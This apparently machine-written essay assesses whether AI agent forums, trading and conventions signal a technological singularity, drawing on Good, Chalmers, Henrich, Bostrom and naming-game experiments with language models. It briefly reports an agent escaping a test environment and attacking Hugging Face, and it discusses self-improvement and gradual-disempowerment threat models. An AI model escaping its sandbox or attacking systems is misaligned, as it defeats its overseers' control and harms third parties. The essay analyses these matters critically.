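# Do AI Agents' Cultures and Economies Show That a Technological Singularity Has Begun?

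## What is claimed and how it can be tested

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for humans to predict or follow. Futurists have written about it for decades as a future event, but in 2026 several heads of AI companies began to describe it as already happening. Part of the evidence offered for this was new. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, had started to post messages to each other, trade and organise themselves into groups. Some commentators saw this as the beginnings of a machine culture and a machine economy.

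### The claim as its proponents make it

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has repeatedly claimed that the singularity has begun. On a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, which LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. He described the singularity as the moment when AI passes human intelligence and improves exponentially, thanks to better algorithms, chips and data. He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", which Electrek (2026) reported alongside his earlier, missed dates for AI. Yet later in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, in 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026).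 This implies that AI had not yet passed human intelligence, which was the main condition in his own description of the singularity.

The statement about agents came at the end of that month, just after the opening of Moltbook, a discussion forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post. On 30 January Bill Lee, a board member of the company BitGo, reacted to the forum with "We're in the singularity", and Musk answered "Yeah." The next day, Musk replied to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports both exchanges.

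In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk repeated his own claim in reply to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 22 November Musk announced that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk named no model and offered no evidence in his post.

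The conclusion stayed the same while the evidence offered for it changed from chips to a forum, then to a break-in, then to a proof. The forum bears directly on what agents do as a group. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, would be strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but it would not be evidence about agent cultures.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a more careful version of the claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that transformative intelligence has always come from social organisation, and that the next leap will come from many humans and agents working together rather than from a single giant mind. They treat Moltbook as an "embryonic" glimpse of that future, but also write that the intelligence explosion is, in a very real sense, already here.

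The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives has defined the word, although Musk did liken it to an event horizon. That definition is hard to test, because people can only be sure they have passed a point of no return when they have tried to go back. Altman's usage is even harder to test. He expects a gradual change during which daily life continues to look normal, and as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, any new capability could then count as another sign of it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, uses it to mean a merging of humans and machines around 2045.

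An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The singularity is what people would experience if the loop ran fast enough. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) conflates the two by defining the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. The loop is much easier to look for than the singularity, because researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research.

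### How agents work and how they come to answer each other

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions over many steps. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or fetch a web page, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) takes an older definition from the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, which requires four properties: autonomy, reactivity (responding to changes in the surroundings), pro-activeness (taking the initiative) and social ability. Present-day agents have all four to some degree, but much of this comes from the software around the model.

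An agent's scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory, tools and schedule. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold behind many of the agents on Moltbook, runs on the user's own machine, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that users typically give the agent a few simple personality traits and then direct it to join the forum. The scaffold can then fetch other agents' posts and place them in the prompt, and the model writes something that fits, a process people describe as agents reading and answering each other.

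Whoever designs the scaffold therefore decides what each agent learns and from which other agents. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which a manager passed proposals, manuscripts and reports between agents as written documents. The agents that proposed experiments did not see one another's proposals. The final reviewers started in new conversations and received only the manuscript, without the code, the data or the earlier discussion. The agent that ran the computations, however, kept a working directory from task to task. An agent's memory in this system therefore depends partly on which files it finds when it starts. Conversations do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training.

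### The terms

A convention is a way of acting that members of a group follow because others in the group do too, such as driving on the left. Culture is broader and consists of the behaviour and information that members of a group learn from one another and that persist in the group. If a thousand agents write in the same style because they run on the same model, that style is not culture by this definition, because none of them learned it from another.

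In cumulative culture, later members of a group build on what earlier ones left, without having to reinvent it all, and reach results none could reach alone. Evans and colleagues call this the "cultural ratchet," a term they borrow from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. This is the kind of culture that matters for the singularity claim, because merely keeping its habits does not make a group more capable.

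An agent economy is the exchange of goods, services or money in which AI agents make the decisions. This definition excludes trading algorithms, even though they deal with each other at enormous scale and for profit. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that these algorithms make up a society of the firms that operate them, because the programs rigidly execute strategies that people chose.

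Agent identity is a set of traits, memories and commitments that an agent keeps across sessions and contexts. A name and a personality in a settings file do not establish an identity, because the user can rewrite the file. Identity is also hard to assign when an agent starts copies of itself, gives them separate tasks and recombines the results, because it is then unclear which of them, if any, is the original.

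Finally, a group of agents is self-sustaining if it can continue without people providing further prompts, money, computing power or repairs. This is a high standard, but talk of a singularity implies it. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group applied a similar standard to the Hugging Face break-in. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all." The models were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

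Lee and colleagues propose their own four conditions for calling a population of agents a society: each agent has its own objectives, shared rules bind the agents, the agents make their own decisions, and the group is large enough and interacts for long enough to produce patterns that no one can explain by examining each member separately. They hold that no existing system meets all four. The list is open to dispute, but it does not require agents to support themselves, so a population could meet every condition while its owners still paid all its bills.

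### From a forum to a singularity

Musk's post does not explain how a forum full of agents would be the start of a singularity. To get from one to the other, something like the following has to be true:

1. Agents interact.
2. Shared norms or trade appear among them.
3. The norms or trade persist, and later agents build on them.
4. The group continues without human support.
5. What the group does raises the capability of AI.
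6. Each rise makes the next one come sooner.

Evidence for an early step is at most very weak evidence for the later ones. A recent experiment shows that a group can make considerable progress and still be far from the last step. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories did research on the platform alphaXiv. The Russian technology site iXBT described the results in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents interacted, exchanging almost 9,500 messages in 229 chats that they had created. They also developed norms, such as publicly withdrawing mistaken claims and counting negative results equally with positive ones. Their work persisted as 936 studies with code and data, and one laboratory launched a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

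But people set the general directions of research, provided the computers and set the budgets. Without these, the community and its journal would stop. The number of papers doesn't show whether the studies made any AI system more capable, much less whether AI progress is accelerating.

A group of agents could also support itself without making AI more capable. For example, agents could cover their own costs for years by writing product descriptions. Contributing to AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. Suppose AI raises some measure of its own research ability by 10 points, the improved version adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. AI would keep improving itself indefinitely, but the total gain would never reach 20 points.

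The uncertainty also compounds. Suppose agents do interact and, for illustration, each of the other five steps has an 80% chance of holding if the one before it holds. The chance that all five hold is then about 33%, or about 59% if each step has a 90% chance. Someone who finds every step plausible should still be much less confident in the conclusion than in each step.

AI could speed up AI research inside a company, under ordinary management, without any agent forming a norm or earning money. Weak evidence on agent cultures would therefore mean only that the cultures don't support the view that an intelligence explosion is under way, not that the view is false. Musk can also be read charitably as treating the forum as a symptom rather than a cause, on the grounds that programs that can keep up this sort of conversation must be getting very capable. That may be true, but the forum is then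 an indirect measure of capability, and direct tests of what models can do are better.

### Five tests

Five questions can be put to any piece of evidence of this kind. They concern authorship, interaction effect, accumulation, self-support and capability feedback.

The test of authorship is whether agents or people produced the material. Posts on Moltbook fail this test by default because a person could pose as any of the site's more than 1.6 million registered agents, which had about 17,000 human owners, Huamani reported. There is also a large middle ground of text that an AI wrote on a topic a human chose, as Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Huamani.

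In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent an instruction document and two sets of further instructions, one for formulating a research question and one for peer review. In all five final runs, the agent went from a question to a revised paper with no research input from humans, so the questions and papers pass this test. The choice of research area does not, because a sentence or two of the instructions told the agent which area to work in. When Fujimura reworded those sentences during 13 earlier trial runs, the agent's proposed topics also changed a lot. A claim that agents "chose" a subject is therefore hard to assess without the full, exact prompt.

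Even when agents write the content themselves, their interaction may not have caused it. Testing for an interaction effect means running the same agents with the same prompts but without access to each other, and seeing whether they do the same thing. Talk of robot uprisings would probably still appear, since a single agent on an empty forum could produce it. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told Huamani that models have trained on Reddit posts and know the science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write a Reddit-style comment full of AI tropes.

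Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Ashery and colleagues as a case that passes the test. In these experiments, populations of agents settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases. The individual agents had no such biases, so the interaction must have produced them. Comparing a group with a single agent is harder when the achievement is more complicated. Evans and colleagues report that some reasoning models already simulate a debate between several perspectives inside a single chain of thought. If that is right, a team of agents that solves a problem should be compared with one agent that has the same total computing budget, rather than one that gets a single quick try.

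Accumulation requires later work to depend on earlier work and get further because of it. The quantum physics system does not meet this test, because its proposers were designed to work without seeing each other's proposals. The alphaXiv agents come closer. They repeated calculations after criticism, re-ran each other's experiments and reportedly found substantial errors in papers by humans, but checking earlier work does not by itself extend it. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers blind with recent human preprints and scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). AI judges may well favour AI prose, so the lower novelty score is stronger evidence than the higher score for rigour. The experimenters also observed that agents often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Clear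 evidence of accumulation would be a series of results in which a fresh agent with the same budget but no access to the archive could not reach the last one.

The platform iLands comes close to a direct test of self-support, because agents there must pay for their own computing. According to *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, 173 of them had run out of money and gone dormant by September. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. Its log for 29 September recorded five days of resources left and no earnings so far, so it fails the test. The company counted over 89,000 agents in early October, but an agent can survive for some time on money that a person put in, so survival alone is not a pass. To pass, an agent would have to cover its computing bill month after month with income from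 customers who have no stake in the experiment, and somebody other than its owner would have to do the repairs.

The singularity claim ultimately depends on capability feedback. To pass this test, agents would have to devise a change to training methods that produces a stronger model, and that model would then have to improve on the change in less time. An agent religion fails, however many converts it makes, because its posts leave the underlying model unchanged unless a developer decides to train on them. Anthropic says that Claude already helps to build more powerful AI, which would be a partial pass, though this is a company's statement about its own product. Humans still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, as Axios noted in August, so the feedback loop still runs through people. This work is the closest to a pass, but it takes place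 inside a company, on the company's projects, and not in an agent culture.

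## Arguments that agent societies could lead to an intelligence explosion

The argument that AI could speed up its own progress is about sixty years old and originally concerned a single machine. Applying it to a society of agents requires further claims about how groups learn, and much of the relevant theory comes from anthropology.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument he built on this definition is short:

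1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than people are.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Step 3 follows fairly easily if people designed the first machine, because a better designer than they are can presumably improve on their best work. But this reasoning covers only the first round. To keep the process going, the next machine has to be sufficiently better at design than its own designer, which was already ultraintelligent. Good treated this as obvious and wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

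Good gave more thought to why anyone would build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. In an earlier version, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that a machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Both versions depend on a guess that extra intelligence is cheap once you have some.

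Good also saw that a machine able to design its successor might not do so. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer does not cover a machine whose owners forbid the work.

In his best-known sentence, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later writers often drop this condition. An intelligence explosion could happen without it, but people would then have less reason to welcome the explosion.

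### Chalmers's premises and what could defeat them

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's paragraph as an argument with explicit premises:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

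Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, which is much more cautious than Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. A forty-year process would fit Chalmers's timeline, but it would probably be too slow for people who think the singularity began last January.

He argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain appears to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and because people working with foresight should be able to produce intelligence if blind evolution could. Going beyond human level depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend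 the training. Since today's language models come from machine learning, this premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

The last premise comes from Good. Chalmers calls its main assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of system. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some scale, and each generation improves on the last by 10%, then 49 generations are enough to reach it from human level. The process can also start below human level if some less intelligent system can already improve itself. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

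Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence and is easier to apply to a group of agents. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that makes a system better at creating systems with more G, in proportion to how much G it has. G must also correlate with some other capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If both conditions hold and the systems actually use their abilities, G will increase explosively and H will increase with it. On this version, a society of agents matters only if it raises a capacity like G. Skill at agreeing on slang would not qualify, because it doesn't make agents better at creating systems with more of that skill.

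Several things could prevent this. Structural obstacles would mean that no capacity amplifies itself, perhaps because human intelligence is already close to a limit, because people cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves, or because each improvement yields a smaller one. Correlation obstacles would leave an AI that gets better and better at programming without getting better at much else. Defeaters, in Chalmers's sense, are whatever stops systems from using abilities that they have:

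- disasters, such as a nuclear war
- shortages of energy, money or other resources
- disinclination, if people or AI systems do not want to build successors
- active prevention by law, money or force

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but thinks a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is most likely to stop one. He responds to the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in ability can produce huge differences in results. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. This argument seems weak because Turing relied on centuries of mathematics, and an equally talented person born in the Stone Age would not have designed a computer. The example supports the importance of culture at least as much as that of individual intelligence.

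A society of AI systems could also slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues that a single system that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors might be enough to start one if it came first, but that other advanced AI systems might be able to control such a system if it came later.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation makes the disagreement about diminishing returns more precise:

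dA/dt = c·A^φ

Here A is AI's ability to do AI research, dA/dt is how fast that ability grows, c sets the overall pace, and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If A doubles, the speed of progress multiplies by 2^φ. That is about 1.4 times for φ = 0.5, exactly 2 times for φ = 1 and about 2.8 times for φ = 1.5. Starting from A = 1 with c = 0.5 a year, A grows like this:

| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
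|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

With φ = 0.5, A = (1 + t/4)², so growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. With φ = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles about every 1.4 years. With φ = 1.5, A = 1/(1 − t/4)², which goes to infinity as t approaches four years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some physical limit would slow the growth before then, but A could become very large first.

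Chalmers describes a more extreme case that he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to φ = 2. Chalmers also describes a pessimistic case in which gains halve with each generation, so their total stays below a fixed limit. The equation can't represent such a limit for any value of φ, because A always grows without limit, however slowly.

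φ combines several effects. More able AI researchers should make discoveries faster, which raises it, but the easy discoveries tend to go first, which lowers it. Some of the work also cannot be hurried. Suppose half of the time on a project goes into thinking and writing code, and half into waiting for computers to finish training runs. An AI that does the thinking and coding ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

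φ is hard to measure, partly because A has no natural unit. Chalmers points out that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Exponential growth in A is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so two people using different scales could disagree about whether progress accelerated over the same period.

Another problem is that the values of A in the table differ by less than 15% after a year, which is well within the error of most attempts to measure research ability. They differ clearly after two years, but if φ = 1.5, half the time before the divergence has passed by then. In reality, c also does not stay constant. If companies buy more chips and hire more people while their AI improves, progress will accelerate even if the AI contributes nothing to it.

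### Culture and the number of learners

Good described a machine that works alone, but Chalmers notes in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers. This group version fits agents well, since anyone with enough computing power can run another thousand copies of a model. Whether those copies would discover anything new depends on how they learn from each other.

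Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled this process to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Older sites in Tasmania contain bone tools that later disappear from the record, so the islanders had apparently lost skills too. Henrich argued that this happened because the isolated population had too few people to learn from.

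In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α. The results also vary, by an amount β, so a few lucky learners surpass the person they copied, and everyone in the next generation copies the best of them.

With the distribution that Henrich uses, the best of N learners is ahead of the group's average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner falls short of the person copied by α − γβ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

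Δz = −α + β(γ + ln N)

Skill accumulates only if this is positive, which requires N > e^(α/β − γ). For a skill with α/β = 8, that means more than about 1,670 learners. If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, average skill stops rising by about 0.9β per generation and starts falling by about 0.5β. For an easier skill with α/β = 6, the threshold is about 230, so a group of 1,000 would still improve. Henrich uses this difference to explain how Tasmanian stone tools could become finer while bone tools vanished.

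The model assumes that learners can identify the best person and choose to copy them, and that learners' errors are independent. If a thousand learners all make the same mistake, they are no more likely than a single learner to produce a lucky improvement for the next generation to copy.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the assumption about copying and the evidence. In simulations, population size made no difference to skill when learners copied the majority or their own parents, and when they copied people at random it mattered only within a certain range of sizes. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents. In the Tasmanian case, they accept only bone points as an artefact that the islanders are known to have given up. Making one involved little more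 than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and the Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Of the eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, only two found the predicted correlation.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is p times as large and the critical population stays the same. For example, if they copy the best person a tenth of the time, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the critical population for α/β = 8 is still about 1,670. They also argued that the negative studies had used census figures when they should have counted the people who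 share information, and that laboratory experiments had supported the theory. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and dismissed the Tasmanian effect as a red herring in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016).

The reply seems right about the mathematics, as long as learners copy success at least sometimes. But its defence of the evidence makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely find out how many people shared information. It is reasonable to conclude that larger groups can accumulate more skill under the right conditions, but not that they generally do.

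In an experiment that Henrich and colleagues cite, people copied successful people more often when some options had clearly higher payoffs, and copied the majority more often when the aim was to match everyone else. Copying the majority helps a group settle on conventions but is a poor way to improve techniques, so a population of agents could agree on conventions very quickly without any sign of cumulative culture. Agents also read whatever their scaffolds fetch, which may be the most popular post rather than the best method.

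### Why copies of one model are different

Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. Random sampling, different prompts and different memories give them some variety, but if the model reliably misunderstands a technique, most copies will get it wrong in the same way. In Henrich's model, human learners who tend to make the same kinds of mistakes have a large α and a small β, and so need a far larger group. If α stays the same and β halves, α/β rises from 8 to 16 and the critical population from about 1,670 to about 5 million.

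Shared errors also make the number of registered agents a poor guide to N, and so to what the group can learn. If a million agents produced only 500 independent attempts between them, N would be closer to 500, and a skill with α/β = 8 would deteriorate. These numbers are only illustrative, since researchers would have to measure α and β for real agents. Running several different models would help, to the extent that their developers had trained them on different data.

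However, unlike Henrich's Tasmanians, agents can copy a file perfectly. A working program does not get worse because few agents have read it. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that both α and β are zero, so skill neither falls nor rises. An agent society may therefore preserve its skills much more easily than a human society of the same size, but it still needs variation and a reliable test of success to improve. A perfect copy of a method is also less useful to an agent whose language model cannot follow it.

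Even well above its threshold, Henrich's model does not produce an explosion. If the population N is constant, skill rises by the same amount in each generation, which corresponds to φ = 0 in the growth equation. If agents got through a generation in minutes instead of decades, skill would rise faster, but still at a constant rate. Adding agents increases the gain per generation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3β to that gain, so going from one million agents to ten million helps no more than going from 100 to 1,000.

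For skill to grow exponentially in this model, every fixed gain in skill would have to multiply the number of learners by the same factor. That is conceivable if better agents earn money or design cheaper chips, making it possible to run many more agents. Exponential growth would also require α not to rise as the remaining improvements become harder to learn. Henrich's scale of skill is as arbitrary as the scale for A, so the model does not rule out an explosion. But the model does not include feedback from skill to the number of learners, so anyone who argues that agent culture could cause an explosion has to justify that feedback separately.

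### Collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a group could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. He called this collective superintelligence, which he defined as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. He imagined a planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times as many people, or about seven quadrillion. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at the same time.

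Bostrom expects groups to do best on problems that they can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. Some AI research fits this description. For example, a thousand agents can each test a different small change to a training method and use a score to see which changes worked. Other parts of AI research don't fit, because somebody has to find out how the changes interact, and a long training run can't start until the decisions about it have been made.

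Bostrom's planet has 700,000 geniuses because people differ in ability. A million copies of a model with ordinary abilities might include no geniuses at all. A million copies of a model as good as Einstein would be formidable, but then most of the credit should go to whoever trained the model, and the important question would again be how capable a single system is.

Trade might help by allowing agents to specialise. Vaesen and colleagues note that specialisation can make a society's culture more complex, even though fewer people learn each skill, because specialists have more time to practise. Agents gain less from practice than people do, because their weights stay the same unless somebody retrains them. An agent that spends all day on contract law improves only its notes. Specialisation could still be worthwhile if the agents use different models or tools, or if each can take only a limited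 amount of text into account at once.

Collective superintelligence is also a level of ability rather than a rate of growth, so a group could reach it and stay there. Bostrom expects further gains because a superintelligence of any kind could eventually develop the technology to create the other kinds, including a single system that thinks faster or better. This is Good's argument with a group as the designer, and it depends on the same assumption about returns.

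### Losing influence without an explosion

Agent cultures and economies could matter even if φ is low. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society through incremental progress in AI, even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that plots to seize power.

They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to give people what they want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies can ignore its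 citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the effects would reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI could use their profits to influence legislation, the resulting laws could favour further automation, and a culture increasingly written by AI could make this seem normal. Each decision to hand something over to AI could be sensible by itself, and people who tried to hold back would be at a disadvantage against competitors who did not.

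One objection is that people would still own the companies and could have AI systems represent them. Shareholders can benefit from a firm without working for it, and a loyal AI adviser might make an ordinary citizen more influential than before. How much this would help depends on how widely people own shares in AI companies, and on whether property rights and elections would survive once the people they benefit no longer contributed much. History is a limited guide, because no society has been able to do without most of its people's labour. The argument also depends on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, which would require a lot of progress but not an intelligence explosion.

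This theory gives agent trade and culture a more direct role than Good's does. Agents that buy from other agents could form an economy in which human customers matter less, whatever the design of the market. But the agents would not need a culture of their own, because human managers who replaced their staff with obedient software could produce much the same result.

### Whether an explosion needs agent culture or trade

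An intelligence explosion does not seem to require agent culture or trade. Good's argument requires only one machine and its successors, and Chalmers's applies to any capacity that amplifies itself, so the feedback could occur entirely within one company.

Even if Evans and colleagues are right that intelligence is always social, a lone AI system doing research wouldn't necessarily run out of ideas soon, because it can draw on human culture, including everything that people have published about AI. It would presumably also read the code and papers of earlier AI systems. If that counts as culture, nearly any intelligence explosion would involve some, but this is a much weaker claim than that agents' forums, norms or markets are driving one.

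They are not sufficient either. Culture can accumulate at a steady pace, as it does in Henrich's model, and trade can grow without the agents becoming more capable. But a culture that copied successful research methods could raise A, and profits that agents spent on computing power could raise c or pay for more agents. An explosion would still require the group to produce better AI researchers, and each improvement would have to make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

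## Laboratory experiments on conventions and cultural transmission

Researchers have mostly used small games to study whether language models copy and improve on one another in the way Henrich's model requires. The games are artificial, but the experimenter writes every prompt, keeps every message and can test the same agents alone.

### The naming game

In a naming game, players try to use the same name for something without anyone telling them which name to use. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with language models. These are the experiments that Lee and colleagues cite as evidence that interaction can create a bias. A run goes like this:

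1. The software picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent gets the same ten letters in random order and chooses one, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the choices match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. The software adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions.
5. The software picks another random pair.

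The prompt tells the model to maximise its own score in a two-player game. It doesn't mention a population, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

A small example shows how agreement can spread anyway. It uses the probabilities that the researchers measured for Meta's model Llama 3.1 with just two names, Q and M. Suppose there are four agents. Agent 1 chooses Q and agent 2 chooses M, so they fail, while agents 3 and 4 both choose M. An agent that has just matched nearly always repeats its choice, and one that has just failed nearly always switches to the name its partner used. When agent 1 meets agent 3, there is therefore a 94% chance that they both choose M. Agent 2 has probably switched to Q and fails again, this time against agent 4. The most likely memories after two interactions are these:

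| Agent | First interaction (own choice, partner's choice) | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, M | M, M | 100% |
| 2 | M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| 3 | M, M | M, M | 99.9% |
| 4 | M, M | M, Q | 16% |

On average, three of the four agents will choose M next. But if you swap the letters throughout, so that agents 3 and 4 start by matching on Q, only about 2.5 of the four will choose Q next. The difference comes mainly from agent 2, which returns to its first choice after two failures 85% of the time if that choice was M, but only 45% if it was Q. A lead for M therefore tends to grow faster than a lead for Q, even though the model chooses the two about equally often when its memory is empty.

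Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three generations of Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters agreed on one by about the 15th population round, a unit of time that scales with group size. Only the Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed at a similar speed. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, as expected, because individual agents already preferred it.

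The runs with only Q and M gave the more interesting results. The researchers also took groups that had already agreed on one name, added committed agents, which always chose the other, and counted how many it took to change the convention.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
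| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The Llama groups clearly had a collective bias that agents with empty memories lacked. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin flipped 40 times would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 runs ended on F, which could also easily be chance.

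In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from zero to two thirds. Llama 3.1 groups that started in complete agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. Their convention depended much more on the model than on the group's history. If every group of the same agents ends up with the same custom, an observer who sees only the result will find it hard to tell whether the group developed the custom or the model had it from the start.

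### How much of this comes from the group

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the work to much larger groups. They first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. There are 1,365 possible memories when an agent remembers five interactions. They then simulated groups from these stored probabilities instead of running a model for every choice. They tested four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive.

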